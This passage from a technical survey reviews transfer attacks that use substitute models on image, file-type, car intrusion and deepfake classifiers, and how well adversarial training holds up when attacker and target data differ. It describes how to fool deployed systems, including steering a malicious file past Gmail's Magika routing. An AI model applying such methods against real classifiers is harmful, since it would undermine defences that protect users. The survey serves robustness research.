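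The target misclassified 84.24% of the examples made with the MNIST-based substitute and 78.72% of those made with the hand-drawn one. Both rates include the roughly 5% of digits that the target gets wrong without an attack. Starting from entirely separate images lowered the misclassification rate by less than 6 points. The hand-drawn substitute was only 67.00% accurate on ordinary digits, but this did little to weaken the attack. In a similar test on traffic signs, examples made with a substitute that was 60.12% accurate transferred about as well as, or better than, those made with two substitutes that were 71.42% accurate.

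Papernot and colleagues repeated the attack on classifiers that Amazon's and Google's services had trained, starting from 100 MNIST test images. After 800 queries, adversarial examples made with a logistic-regression substitute fooled Amazon's model 96.19% of the time and Google's 88.94%. Amazon's model was also a logistic regression, which is easy to imitate and attack. The researchers had supplied the services' training data themselves, from a public benchmark for an easy task. The results are therefore good evidence that an outsider can learn a lot from labels, but weaker evidence that the attack would work against a company that trains on its own data for a harder problem.

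The digit model from the running example shows why labels can replace the target's data. Suppose the attacker takes one image that the target labels 3 and one that it labels 7, blends them gradually, and finds the blend at which the label changes. At that point

$$w_t^\top x + b = 0$$

The attacker knows $x$, so this is a linear equation in the target's 784 weights and its constant. With 784 independent equations, the attacker can find the weights up to a common scale, which does not affect FGSM. Then $p = 1$ and the transfer attack is as strong as a white-box one, even if every image the attacker used came from their own family's handwriting.

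The attacker's images still matter, because the labels carry no information about the weights for pixels that are black in every query, such as those in the corners. The attacker has to guess those weights. The extra points that Papernot and colleagues generate help because they change pixels in directions the original images may not cover.

A deep network has no single set of weights to solve for, so a substitute can only approximate it. Papernot and colleagues measured how closely by checking how often the signs of the substitute's and the target's gradients agreed at each pixel. The signs in two random patterns agreed about half the time at every pixel. The substitute and the target agreed more often in the middle of the image, where the digits are, and their agreement increased over the rounds of queries. Training on the target's labels had aligned the substitute's gradients with the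 target's, even though the attacker had none of the target's training images.

Attackers with query access did not defeat every defence. Papernot and colleagues also trained MNIST targets on FGSM examples, recomputing the examples throughout training. When the perturbation budget was 0.15 in training and 0.3 in the attack, examples from the query-trained substitute succeeded 38.54% of the time. FGSM examples computed on the target itself succeeded only 10.12% of the time, so this is another case where training distorted the local gradient without removing the weak points. When the training budget was also 0.3, the substitute's examples succeeded just 1.31% of the time. The attack procedure was the same in both tests, so the improvement came from the larger training budget. However, these were all one-step attacks, and PGD might have done much better than 1.31% against a network trained only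 on FGSM examples.

### Substitutes trained on no real images

*DaST* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2020) also removed the need for starting images. It trains a generator and a substitute together. The generator turns random numbers into images, the target labels them, and the substitute learns to reproduce the target's outputs. The generator learns to produce images on which the two models' outputs still differ, so each batch should contain something new for the substitute to learn. An extra term in the generator's loss pushes it to cover all the classes.

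Zhou and colleagues compared the result with a substitute trained in the ordinary way on the same dataset as the target. The table gives the success rates of BIM on images that the target classified correctly before the attack. The Azure model is the digit classifier from a Microsoft tutorial, which the researchers ran as a web service.

| Target | Substitute trained on the target's dataset | No real images, target returns scores | No real images, target returns labels only |
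|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST network | 85.70% | 96.36% | 64.61% |
| CIFAR-10 network | 59.18% | 59.71% | 28.42% |
| Azure's MNIST model | 66.25% | 96.42% | 98.35% |

When the target returned its scores for every class, an attacker with no data did at least as well as one with the full training set, except with PGD on CIFAR-10, where the same-data substitute did better, at 35.40% against 29.10%. The attacker without data did well on CIFAR-10 partly because it changed the images more, by about a sixth on average. When the target returned only labels, this attacker lost 21 points on MNIST and 31 on CIFAR-10.

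On Azure, the substitute trained using only the labels the target returned beat the one trained on the target's training set by 32 points, but some of that gap may reflect a badly chosen baseline. The target, a tutorial model, had only 91.93% accuracy, which is low for MNIST, and Zhou and colleagues describe it as too simple. Their same-data substitute was a network with five convolutional layers, which may have had little in common with the target. A substitute trained on the target's labels learns the target's own boundary, whatever kind of model the target is.

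The attack also needed many queries on Azure, about 2 million when the model returned scores and 20 million when it returned labels. Zhou and colleagues argue that these queries are hard to trace because every image is different, but an operator could still notice the volume or charge for it.

### What the original data are worth

In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025) study how much an attacker can learn with far fewer queries. Their subject is model stealing, in which the attacker uses the same method to get a working copy of the target. They reviewed 44 papers on stealing image classifiers and found that only 18% gave the attacker different images for the same task, a situation they consider highly plausible because images are so easy to collect. Suya and colleagues found a similar gap in research on adversarial attacks.

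Oliynyk and colleagues then trained 180 substitutes against each of three CIFAR-10 classifiers, varying the data, the architecture and the number of queries. They measured fidelity, the share of CIFAR-10 test images that the substitute and the target label the same way. The table shows the results for their most accurate target and a ResNet-18 substitute. The related images come from CINIC-10, a dataset with the same ten classes, and the artificial ones from the image generator Stable Diffusion.

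| Number of queries | Target's original images | Related images | Artificial images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 82.68% | 73.41% | 67.10% |
| 5,000 | 88.94% | 84.06% | 72.14% |
| 20,000 | 94.13% | 89.12% | 69.16% |
| 45,000 | 95.44% | 91.76% | 74.00% |

The original images gave the attacker an advantage of about 9 points with 1,000 queries but less than 4 with 45,000. An attacker with 20,000 related images did about as well as one with 5,000 originals, so for this target, four times as many queries made up for not having the original data. The artificial images were much less useful. Oliynyk and colleagues found that they were too easy, since substitutes scored far better on held-out artificial images than on real ones. 45,000 queries is fewer than the number of images in CIFAR-10's training set and a tiny fraction of what DaST used, so a query limit in the millions would not prevent this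 kind of copying.

The gap between original and related images may be too small. CINIC-10 combines CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images, so unless the researchers removed the CIFAR-10 images, the attacker's "related" data included some of the target's data. The substitute had also been pretrained on ImageNet.

Fidelity is also only loosely related to an attack's success. DaST's substitute for CIFAR-10 classified 25.15% of test images correctly, yet its adversarial examples fooled the target more than half the time. A substitute could also agree with the target on nearly every ordinary image and still have gradients that point in different directions from the target's. Oliynyk and colleagues did not test adversarial examples, so how much the original data would help an attacker who can send 1,000 or 45,000 queries remains unmeasured.

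### Twenty images and no queries

An attacker cannot make up for missing data this way if the operator hides the target's answers. Li, Guo and Chen (2020), in *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks against DNNs*, study an attacker who cannot query the target and has at most 20 images. For each image they want to alter, they train a new substitute on that image and a few others, half of them from a second class.

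Li and colleagues train an autoencoder, a network that takes in an image and produces another, because an ordinary classifier memorises such a small set. They pick one example image from each class and train the network to produce it whenever the input is from that class. The network therefore has to distinguish the classes. Because it must also output a full image, it retains more general visual structure than a classifier that only outputs one of two labels.

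They tested the attack on 5,000 ImageNet images and eight well-known networks trained on ImageNet. The networks' average accuracy was 87.55% without an attack. The table gives their average accuracy on the altered images, so lower figures mean a stronger attack.

| Substitute | Accuracy at ε = 0.1 | Accuracy at ε = 0.08 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, 20 images | 81.29% | 81.64% |
| Autoencoder, 20 images | 31.26% | 43.11% |
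| ResNet-50 trained on the targets' dataset | 36.26% | 39.24% |

At the larger budget, the attack built from 20 images worked better than the one built from the 1.2 million images used to train the targets. At the smaller budget it worked worse, so the autoencoder may need large changes to the image to work well. A budget of 0.1 lets each pixel change by about 25 of its 255 brightness steps, three times as much as in the deepfake tests, and Li and colleagues note that visible patterns sometimes appear. They also strengthened their own attack with an extra step that enlarges the disturbance inside the network, but they seem not to have done the same for the ResNet-50 baseline, which would probably have been stronger with it.

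The comparison between the two small substitutes is more convincing. Both were trained on the same 20 images, but attacks made with one, an ordinary classifier, barely lowered the targets' accuracy, while attacks made with the other reduced it by more than half. A developer who tested only the ordinary classifier's attacks would have concluded that an attacker with so little data is harmless.

This attacker had little data, but it was not very different from the target's, because all the images came from ImageNet's validation set, which was produced by the same process as its training set. *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer* describes a related attack by Bose and colleagues (2020), in which the attacker also cannot query the target and has a separate sample from the target's distribution. Neither attack was tested with images that the attacker had collected independently.

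Li and colleagues came closer to a real attack when they tested Clarifai's commercial celebrity-recognition system because, unlike in the tests on MetaMind, Amazon and Google, the attackers did not supply the target's training data. With ten face images for each substitute, they reduced the system's accuracy from 100% to 15.40% at $\epsilon = 0.1$ and 33.67% at $\epsilon = 0.08$. Attacks using a face-recognition network trained on millions of images reduced it to 14.29% and 21.85%. This larger network isn't a same-data baseline, because nobody outside the company knows how the network's training images compare with Clarifai's. The results show that an attacker with very few face images can greatly reduce accuracy, and that more data still help when $\epsilon$ is smaller.

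They also report that an adversarially trained ResNet had 39.24% accuracy on examples from their attack, and they conclude that ordinary adversarial training is not secure against it. The 39.24% figure overstates the damage from the attack, because the same ResNet had only 54.12% accuracy on examples from the ordinary 20-image classifier, which hardly affected the undefended networks. The ResNet would probably have made many of its errors without any attack, since adversarial training tends to lower clean accuracy on ImageNet. The 15-point difference between the two substitutes is a better estimate of what the stronger one added, and it is much smaller than the 50-point difference on undefended networks.

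### Substitutes from another domain

*Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer* examines targeted attacks in which the substitute and the target do not even share a task, because they have no classes in common. For example, the attacker might want the target to classify an image as a spider but have a substitute trained only on beetles and other unrelated classes.

The attacker first sends the target some ordinary images from each of the substitute's classes and records the labels it returns. If the target often labels beetles as spiders, the attacker uses the substitute to make an image look more like a beetle, hoping that the target will label it a spider. The researchers tested this on two divisions of ImageNet into separate groups of 15 broad classes. One division was easier because both groups contained some dogs, cats and vehicles, though of different kinds. In the other, the substitute's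 group contained all the dogs, and the target's contained all the cats and most of the vehicles. The researchers also used substitutes trained on ImageNet's objects to attack networks that recognise places, such as rooms and landscapes.

They report reliable attacks for a variety of target classes in each setting. Attacks that changed the substitute's internal representation of the image tended to transfer better than those aimed at its final answer. This makes sense if the two networks share features but not classes, since the boundary between beetles and ladybirds doesn't help against a target that has neither class. Matching the classes at the start requires some queries, but the attacker needs only labels for unaltered images, so these queries would be hard to distinguish from normal use.

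In *CDTA*, Li, Wu and colleagues go further and assume that the attacker can't query the target and doesn't know its classes. They train a network on ImageNet without using its labels, by teaching it to give similar outputs for two altered copies of the same image. The attack then changes an image to move this network's internal features and output as far as possible from their original values. Li, Wu and colleagues argue that a network trained without labels is less tied to any one classification task, so disturbing its features is more likely to disturb a network trained for something else.

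They attacked 16 classifiers, four for each of four collections. The table gives the average success rate on each collection for a standard momentum attack, the earlier cross-domain method with the best average, and CDTA.

| Images the target classifies | Momentum attack (MIM) | Earlier cross-domain method | CDTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comic books | 35% | 74% | 84% |
| Flowers | 17% | 21% | 28% |
| Birds | 18% | 57% | 82% |
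| Food | 45% | 89% | 94% |

An attacker's chances depend heavily on the attack method. Against the bird classifiers, the standard attack succeeded less than one time in five and a better attack four times in five, so an estimate based on the standard attack would be far too low. But the flower classifiers resisted all three attacks. CDTA's success against individual classifiers ranged from 15.8% on one flower network to 94.6% on one food network, and an attacker who can't query the target has no obvious way to know in advance how vulnerable it is.

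These figures have no same-data baseline, so we can't say how much of the attack's weaker results on flowers comes from the mismatch. The flower classifiers might resist even an attacker whose substitute was trained on flowers. As with the deepfake detectors, shared pretraining is a possible complication. If these targets started from networks pretrained on ImageNet, the domains were less separate than they look. Mamede and colleagues also found that the best of many substitutes does far better than the average one, so one failed attack from one domain is weak evidence that an attack from another would fail.

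### Google's file-type classifier

In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) examined Magika, a neural network that Google uses in Gmail and has also released publicly. Gmail checks attachments with scanners that specialise in particular file types, and Magika helps decide which scanner should receive each file. If an attacker can make Magika mistake a PDF for something else, the file may go to a scanner that isn't designed to detect malicious PDFs.

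At the time, Gmail used the same Magika weights as the public version, so attacks did not need to transfer from one model to another. White-box attacks changed Magika's output about 90% of the time by altering a few bytes. With permission from Gmail's team, the researchers also sent a malicious file past the whole system between two of their own accounts, and then worked with Google on a defence.

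The simplest option was to retrain the model with a new random seed and keep the result private. The seed determines the network's starting weights and the order of the training files. With ten bytes changed, attacks made on one such model succeeded against another 35% of the time, compared with about 90% for the white-box attack. But success approached the white-box level when the attacker trained more models with other seeds and looked for changes that fooled all of them together.

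Changing the random seed does not change the training data. Nasr and colleagues trained their substitutes on 20 million files, which they gathered from similar sources by following Magika's published method. The attacker in this test therefore had excellent data and lacked only the target's weights. The fall from 90% to 35% doesn't measure what Google gains by keeping its training files secret, and the study did not test a substitute trained on a clearly different collection.

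The result is still relevant to a developer who hopes that a data mismatch will protect them. Changing the seed, the architecture or the choice of bytes that the model reads all made transfer harder for an attacker with one substitute. In each case an attacker who could afford many substitutes recovered much of the loss, and with the hidden choice of bytes, a large enough collection brought success above 90%. A difference in data might be harder to overcome, since an attacker can't produce the missing files by running the training again. But if the attacker's substitutes vary enough to cover what the target has learned, the same approach could work. (PubDef, which the section on proposed changes describes, leaves attackers who train their own substitutes out of the threats it covers.)

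Nasr and colleagues also tried what they call adversarial training. For every batch of files, they made adversarial examples on the public model and trained the private model on them along with the clean files. In this report's terms, this is fixed-substitute retraining, because the public model never changes. It helped against attacks that changed no more bytes than the training examples did, but attacks that changed more bytes succeeded almost every time. Accuracy on clean files fell from 99% to 97% when the training examples had up to 10 altered bytes, and below 90% when they had up to 15. They abandoned the approach because even a small loss of accuracy affects so many users, and because an attacker could retrain their own substitutes in the same way.

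The perturbation budget is a particular problem for files, because an attacker can often change a thousand bytes without affecting how the file works, and nobody looks at bytes as they would a photograph. An attacker with a poor substitute model can therefore compensate by making a larger change, with almost no downside. A weak substitute hinders attacks on images more, because large changes to an image are visible.

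The defence that Google adopted relies on a secret key rather than on secret training data. Before the model reads a file, a simplified form of encryption uses the key to replace and mix the bytes within each block of 16. The developer trains the model on files scrambled with the same key. An attacker can train a substitute with another key, but its gradients then describe a different relationship between the original bytes and the answer. The scrambling has to change the values in a way that the attacker can't undo. Reordering the inputs would not be enough for a model such as the digit classifier, which would learn the same weights in a new order.

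One round of scrambling made transfer much harder with little loss of accuracy, and it added less than a microsecond per file. More rounds made the files too difficult for the model to learn from. In the main test, the attacker trained 512 substitutes with different keys and seeds on data similar to the target's, and needed to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. Since the data were similar, this protection does not depend on a data mismatch.

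The defence depends on keeping the key and the weights secret. Nasr and colleagues say that an attacker with full access could still succeed, as could one who sends the deployed system enough queries. They don't claim to stop examples made on entirely unrelated models, and very large changes can fool the classifier even when the new bytes are random. They wanted Magika to no longer be the weakest part of Gmail's defences, and the tests suggest that they succeeded against attackers who start from the public version.

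## Adversarially trained models tested under data mismatch

Most of the targets in the last two sections were not adversarially trained. Attacks on them show how much less effective an attacker is without the target's data, but not whether adversarial training still protects against that attacker. To find out, researchers can adversarially train a target using only its own data, then attack it through two substitutes, one trained on the same data and one on different data. If the target resists the first attack but not the second, the concern behind DODEM is justified.

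Three studies from 2024 to 2026 come close to this design. In all three, adversarial training gave less protection in at least some of the tests where the datasets differed. The inputs under attack usually changed too, so it is hard to say which change was responsible.

### Bing and Google photographs again

Marchiori, Alecci and colleagues (2025), in *DUMB and DUMBer*, repeated the DUMB experiments with adversarially trained targets. They kept the three tasks, two sources of photographs, three architectures and four class balances, which give 24 model designs per task. They trained each design once normally and in nine ways with altered images. For each task, the 24 normally trained models served as substitutes against all 240 targets. Across the three tasks, seven gradient attacks gave 120,960 tests, and simple edits such as blurring gave another 8,640.

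In each of the nine strategies, altered images make up a fifth of the training set. Three strategies use noise or simple edits, and six use gradient attacks:

| Strategy | Altered images |
|---|---|
| FGSM | Made with FGSM at a fixed budget of 0.2 |
| PGD | Made with PGD at the same budget |
| Ensemble | A mixture of the two |
| Surrogate | Made on other architectures with the same data source and class balance |
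| Curriculum | Made in advance with FGSM, with a budget that grows during training |
| Adaptive | Recomputed during training, also with a growing budget |

Only adaptive training recomputes the adversarial examples as the target changes, so it is the only strategy close to min-max training. The others, including the one called PGD, are forms of fixed-substitute retraining. None of the nine strategies uses examples from a model trained on the other source of photographs, so the experiments can show whether a target is vulnerable without DODEM's remedy, but not whether the remedy works.

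The strategies cost little on unaltered photographs. Average F1 scores changed by 0.14% or less, except under ensemble training, which lowered them by 4.26%.

Marchiori and colleagues measure protection by the attack mitigation rate (AMR), the relative fall in an attack's success after adversarial training:

$$\mathrm{AMR} = \frac{\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{before}} - \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{before}}}$$

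The success rates cover only images that the model classified correctly before the attack. If training cuts an attack's success from 80% to 20%, the mitigation rate is 75%. If success rises from 2% to 3%, the rate is −50%, although the target misclassifies only one more image in a hundred. Marchiori and colleagues count anything below −100% as −100%. When they compare the DUMB cases, they leave out attacks that succeeded less than 40% of the time before training.

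Averaging these rates can be misleading. Suppose training cuts one attack's success rate from 10% to 2% and raises another's from 80% to 96%. The two mitigation rates are 80% and −20%, which average 30%, but the attacks' average success rate rises from 45% to 49%.

DUMBer presents the mitigation rate for each case only in a chart. According to the text, adversarial training generally worked best when the substitute and target shared an architecture. On the men-versus-women task, mitigation dropped significantly when the dataset source differed. The drop was less evident on the other two tasks, but they provide little evidence for the cleanest test of the source, which compares C3 with C7. After the weaker attacks were excluded, few tests remained in C7 for bicycles and motorbikes, or in either C3 or C7 for cats and dogs.

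The men-versus-women result gives some support to DODEM's premise, because targets trained on same-source examples were less well protected against different-source attacks. However, DUMBer builds on the testbed of Alecci and colleagues, where the attacked images appear to come from the substitute's own source. If so, the targets' training may not have carried over to unfamiliar photographs, regardless of which model altered them. Researchers could separate the two explanations by using both substitutes to attack the same set of photographs.

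### When training backfired

Adversarial training made the attack more successful in 20.53% of the tests. Marchiori and colleagues report the highest failure rates in C4 (32.00%), where the substitute matches the target only on dataset source, and C8 (28.70%), where it matches on nothing. They conclude that failures are concentrated where the attacker's model and data differ most from the target's. But these percentages are each case's share of all the failures, and the cases differ greatly in size. Of the 24 substitutes that attack each target, six fall in C4, six in C8 and one in C1, where everything matches.

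We can estimate the failure rate within each case by multiplying its share of the failures by 20.53% and dividing by its share of the tests:

| Architecture | Class balance | Same source | Different source |
|---|---|---|---|
| same | same | 8% (C1) | 11% (C5) |
| same | different | 12% (C2) | 12% (C6) |
| different | same | 27% (C3) | 24% (C7) |
| different | different | 26% (C4) | 24% (C8) |

(The estimates are approximate. If an attack never succeeded before training, the mitigation rate would divide by zero, and some cases may have lost more tests for this reason than others.)

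Across the whole testbed, adversarial training backfired about as often when the attacker had collected their own photographs (20%) as when the substitute's data came from the same source as the target's (21%). The failures against different-source substitutes were also milder, with an average mitigation rate of −30% in C7 compared with −44% in C3. A different architecture roughly doubled the failure rate, from about 12% to 25%.

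Most of the failures were small in absolute terms. Nearly three quarters were against attacks that had succeeded less than 20% of the time before training, where an extra error or two can produce a large negative mitigation percentage. Adaptive training had the best results against strong attacks, with mitigation of up to 96.69% on bicycles and motorbikes, but it also had the worst failures, which averaged −52.56%.

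All the substitutes in these tests had ordinary training. Even in C1, the attacker computes the perturbation on the undefended version of the target rather than the hardened one. This weakness, which DODEM's "white-box" tests share, probably makes all of the defences look stronger than they are.

### Intrusion detectors in three cars

A larger gap appears in *CANEDERLI* (Marchiori and Conti, 2024), an earlier study of intrusion detection in vehicles. A car's electronic units exchange messages over an internal network called the CAN bus. An intruder with access can flood the network or send false messages, so manufacturers can install a model that classifies messages as normal or as one of three kinds of intrusion. Marchiori and Conti trained three small architectures on traffic from each of three cars, a Hyundai Sonata, a Kia Soul and a Chevrolet Spark. They used all nine detectors as both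 substitutes and targets, with four gradient attacks at three perturbation budgets.

In their terms, a white-box attacker has the same car and the same model as the target, a gray-box attacker has only one of the two, and a black-box attacker has neither. The table gives F1 scores averaged over the three architectures. A lower score under attack means a more successful attack.

| Training of the target | No attack | White-box | Gray-box | Black-box |
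|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.997 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Fine-tuned on adversarial examples | 0.43 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Adaptive online training | 0.995 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.66 |

Against ordinary detectors, an attacker using data from a different car and a different model from the target's did as well as one who matched both. The four classes are equally common, so guessing would score about 0.25. The attacks had already pushed the detectors close to that score, leaving little room for better data to help.

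After adaptive online adversarial training, which recomputes the adversarial examples for every batch, detectors scored 0.92 under white-box attack but only 0.66 under black-box attack. DODEM's argument depends on this pattern, in which targets resist an attacker with matching data but struggle against one without it.

The inputs are again the problem. The attacked messages seem to come from the substitute's car, so a detector trained on the Hyundai has to classify messages from the Kia. Marchiori and Conti point out that normal traffic has different properties in different vehicles, so a Hyundai detector might misclassify even unaltered messages from a Kia. They don't report how well each detector does on unaltered traffic from the other cars, so we can't tell how much of the fall from 0.92 to 0.66 is due to adversarial examples.

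The gray-box results also don't show which mismatch matters, because they pool attackers who have the wrong car with attackers who have the wrong architecture. The gray-box score of 0.78 is almost exactly halfway between the other two scores. If the effects of the two mismatches add up, the score would fall there whether the car accounted for the whole loss, the architecture did, or both contributed. Averaging the two kinds of gray-box attacker separately would answer the question without new experiments.

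It is also unclear whether an intruder could send these messages. The researchers converted each message's contents to bits, and the attacks change features by up to 0.3. A bit can only be 0 or 1, so an attacker would have to round the altered values, which might undo much of the attack.

In the car experiments, fine-tuning on adversarial examples gave the best scores under attack but reduced the average F1 on clean traffic from 0.997 to 0.43. Adaptive online training, which also trains on the legitimate inputs in every batch, gave almost the same protection and kept clean performance intact. If DODEM's targets were retrained on altered examples alone, these results suggest that mixing in clean data would have prevented much of their loss of clean accuracy, with no change to the substitutes.

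### Deepfakes from an unfamiliar dataset

Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026), in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, applied the DUMB cases to five deepfake detectors: Xception, UCF, RECCE, SPSL and SRM. They trained all five on FaceForensics++, a dataset of real faces and fakes made by four methods. They attacked the detectors with FGSM, PGD and FPBA, using an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 9/255. FPBA is designed to fool detectors of generated images by disturbing frequency patterns as well as pixels.

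They then retrained the detectors from scratch with one altered image for every four clean ones. They made the altered images in advance from the training set, so this too is fixed-substitute retraining, even when the attack is PGD. They tested the detectors on FaceForensics++ and on Celeb-DF-V2, whose fakes come from a face-swapping method that FaceForensics++ does not contain. The table gives attack success rates in per cent, averaged over the detectors and the three attacks.

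| Altered images in training | FaceForensics++, same architecture (C1) | FaceForensics++, other architecture (C3) | Celeb-DF, same architecture (C5) | Celeb-DF, other architecture (C7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.7 | 68.7 | 53.0 | 55.8 |
| PGD | 20.2 | 34.2 | 58.4 | 59.9 |
| PGD, made on several architectures | 16.1 | 14.4 | 55.7 | 54.1 |
| FGSM | 31.5 | 37.1 | 66.1 | 66.0 |
| FPBA | 28.6 | 44.3 | 47.5 | 51.7 |
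| All three attacks | 1.1 | 20.1 | 59.1 | 60.8 |
| All three, made on several architectures | 5.2 | 6.2 | 57.3 | 57.0 |

PGD training cut the attacks' success rate on FaceForensics++ from 85.7% to 20.2%, but on Celeb-DF the rate rose from 53.0% to 58.4%, and with FGSM training it rose to 66.1%. Using adversarial examples from several architectures in PGD training lowered the success rate of attacks that used other architectures from 34.2% to 14.4% on FaceForensics++, but by only about 6 percentage points on Celeb-DF.

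Serrano and colleagues nevertheless report a mitigation rate of +10.3% for PGD training on Celeb-DF with the same architecture. The sign is positive because the calculation compares different things. After training, it uses the average over all three attacks, 58.4%. Before training, it uses PGD alone, which succeeded 65.1% of the time because PGD was the strongest of the three. If we use the three-attack average of 53.0% as the starting point, the sign changes:

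$$\frac{65.1 - 58.4}{65.1} = +10.3\% \qquad\qquad \frac{53.0 - 58.4}{53.0} = -10.2\%$$

The same problem affects the other strategies that train on a single attack. It works against FPBA training, since FPBA was the weakest attack on Celeb-DF:

| Altered images in training | Reported mitigation on Celeb-DF (C5) | With the three-attack average as baseline |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | +10.3% | −10.2% |
| PGD, made on several architectures | +14.4% | −5.1% |
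| FGSM | −36.6% | −24.7% |
| FPBA | −4.4% | +10.4% |

So the strategy that appears to help on Celeb-DF made things worse, and one that appears to do harm helped a little.

### Input shift instead of a mismatched substitute

The substitutes and the targets were all trained on FaceForensics++, and only the attacked images came from Celeb-DF, so these results don't test whether adversarial training fails when the attacker has different training data. In the original DUMB scheme, C5 and C7 mean that the substitute and the target were trained on data from different sources. Here the same labels mean that the attacked images come from a different dataset than the one used to train both models.

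Every substitute in Serrano and colleagues' experiment was trained on the defender's own dataset, so the experiment does not test their conclusion that attackers "do not require access to the defender's data distribution" to degrade detection. An attacker without that access would train a substitute on other data, such as Celeb-DF or faces they had gathered themselves.

The distinction changes what a developer should do. If Serrano and colleagues had followed DODEM's procedure, the detectors would have trained on FaceForensics++ images with different perturbations, but still not on any images from Celeb-DF. The more direct remedy is to collect more varied faces and manipulations, then do adversarial training on those.

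The Celeb-DF figures should be interpreted cautiously, even as evidence about input shift. The paper defines success as the share of attacked images that the detector misclassifies, which seems to include images it would have misclassified without an attack. There were probably many of these, because before adversarial training the detectors' AUC (the probability that a random fake scores higher than a random real image) was only 79.8% on Celeb-DF, compared with 95.4% on FaceForensics++. PGD training raised the Celeb-DF AUC to 81.7%, so the detectors became slightly better at ranking unfamiliar images. They could still have made more errors if training shifted their scores relative to the threshold for calling an image fake. The error rate on unaltered Celeb-DF images would show how much of the 5-point rise is due to the attacks.

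Before adversarial training, the same-architecture PGD attack succeeded 99.6% of the time on FaceForensics++ but only 65.1% on Celeb-DF, where examples from other architectures did slightly better, at 66.7%. The drop is hard to explain because this attack appears to use the target's own gradients on both datasets, and unfamiliar faces shouldn't protect a network this well against such an attack. The two sets of images may have differed in some way that weakened the perturbations, such as how the researchers processed or stored them. If so, the same difference could have affected the tests after adversarial training.

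Lin Li and colleagues (2023) studied input shift on a larger scale with their benchmark, *OODRobustBench*. They took 706 models trained for robustness, tested them under 23 shifts in the input distribution, and found that robustness fell severely. Models that were more robust on familiar inputs were generally more robust on unfamiliar ones too. These tests varied only the inputs, so they don't measure the effect of a mismatched substitute either.

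The deepfake detectors don't follow that second pattern. Training on all three attacks gave the best protection on FaceForensics++, where attacks succeeded only 1.1% of the time, but left the detectors worse off on Celeb-DF than no adversarial training. Serrano and colleagues suggest that the detectors overfitted to the perturbations they had seen. Their results for separate attacks fit this explanation. After FGSM training, FGSM succeeded at most 1.4% of the time on FaceForensics++, while PGD still succeeded more than half the time against four of the five detectors. A detector that learns to recognise the traces of one attack may gain little general robustness that carries over to new faces. Min-max training recomputes the perturbations as the model changes, so it should be less prone to this overfitting, but the study did not include it.

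### Adversarially trained substitutes

The attackers in DUMBer and the deepfake study used substitutes with ordinary training, and those in the car study seem to have done the same. An attacker who expects an adversarially trained target might train their substitute the same way. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) tested whether this helps, using 5,000 ImageNet images and an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255. An attack counted as successful if it changed the target's prediction.

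Adversarial training was a very effective defence against transfer attacks that used ordinary substitutes. LGV, one of the strongest transfer attacks, fooled an undefended ResNet-50 about 90% of the time and an adversarially trained one less than 3% of the time. AutoAttack, which had white-box access, fooled the same adversarially trained network 43.84% of the time, so LGV missed nearly all of the network's weaknesses.

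The gap was similar against the strongest defences. AutoAttack succeeded about 26% of the time against Swin-L, a large transformer near the top of a public ranking of robust models, while every pure transfer attack succeeded less than 1.2% of the time.

Djilani and colleagues then replaced the ordinary substitutes with adversarially trained ones. GHOST is a transfer attack that varies the substitute's internal connections. BASES combines several substitutes and queries the target to decide how to weight them, so it isn't a pure transfer attack.

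| Attack | Undefended ResNet-50, ordinary substitutes | Undefended ResNet-50, hardened substitutes | Hardened Swin-L, ordinary substitutes | Hardened Swin-L, hardened substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GHOST | 49.36% | 17.95% | 0.53% | 8.16% |
| BASES | 81.08% | 17.94% | 1.26% | 12.55% |

GHOST became about 15 times as successful against the hardened target, reaching almost a third of the white-box rate. Hardened substitutes added between 6 and 7 percentage points to the success rate, averaged over attacks and robust targets. Against the undefended target, their success rate was on average 35 points lower than that of ordinary substitutes.

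The account of fragile features plausibly explains this. An attack built on a standard network uses its perturbation budget on faint patterns that a hardened target relies on less, so it has little effect. An attack built on a hardened substitute has to alter the more visible features that the substitute still uses, which a hardened target is likely to use too. In the earlier formula, the target's gradient has become smaller and less aligned with the gradients of ordinary substitutes.

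Djilani and colleagues also tested a defence that combined a hardened network with a standard one. It was the second most robust to AutoAttack of the defences they tested, but several transfer attacks were more successful against it than against much simpler adversarially trained networks. They suggest that its standard half made it vulnerable to ordinary substitute models.

This complicates the finding in *Defense That Attacks* that examples from adversarially trained networks transfer better than those from standard ones. The amount of adversarial training may explain the difference. Djilani and colleagues contrast their "extremely robust" models with earlier work on substitutes trained against very small perturbations. These substitutes may keep many of the fragile features that undefended targets use. An attacker who doesn't know whether the target is hardened could therefore hedge by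 using both standard and adversarially trained substitutes.

Testing a defence only against substitutes with ordinary training will make a hardened target look safer than it is. This probably affects both DUMBer's estimates of mitigation and the FaceForensics++ results, where attack success fell to 1.1%. The size of the error is unknown, because the ImageNet results may not apply to two-class tasks with much larger perturbation budgets.

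Djilani and colleagues used ImageNet classifiers throughout and did not deliberately vary the data. DUMBer varies the data but uses only substitutes trained without adversarial training. None of the studies in this section varies the data and the substitute's training method separately, so we don't know whether adversarially training the substitute would help an attacker as much when its data differs from the target's as when the data matches.

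They might gain more, because adversarial training pushes a substitute away from faint marks and towards the shape of the digit. In the example of the two scanners, the grey edge and the specks each appear in only one collection, while the shape of a 7 is the same in both. A hardened substitute trained on the second scanner's images might therefore attack a hardened target trained on the first scanner's images almost as well as a substitute trained on the same data as the target could.

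Testing this would require a min-max-trained target and four kinds of substitute, trained on either the target's source or another source, with either ordinary or adversarial training. All four would have to attack the same images, drawn from the target's own distribution, to avoid input shift. Marchiori and colleagues already have most of what this test needs. Their 240 models for each task include adaptively trained ones from both Bing and Google, but they used the adaptively trained ones only as targets. Adding targets retrained on examples from the other source's substitutes would provide the comparison that DODEM left out.

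## Proposed changes to adversarial training

DODEM, which replaces the substitute's data, is one of several proposed changes to adversarial training. Most of the others address transfer attacks in general and deal more with the architecture or training method of the attacker's model than with its data.

### Examples from several fixed models

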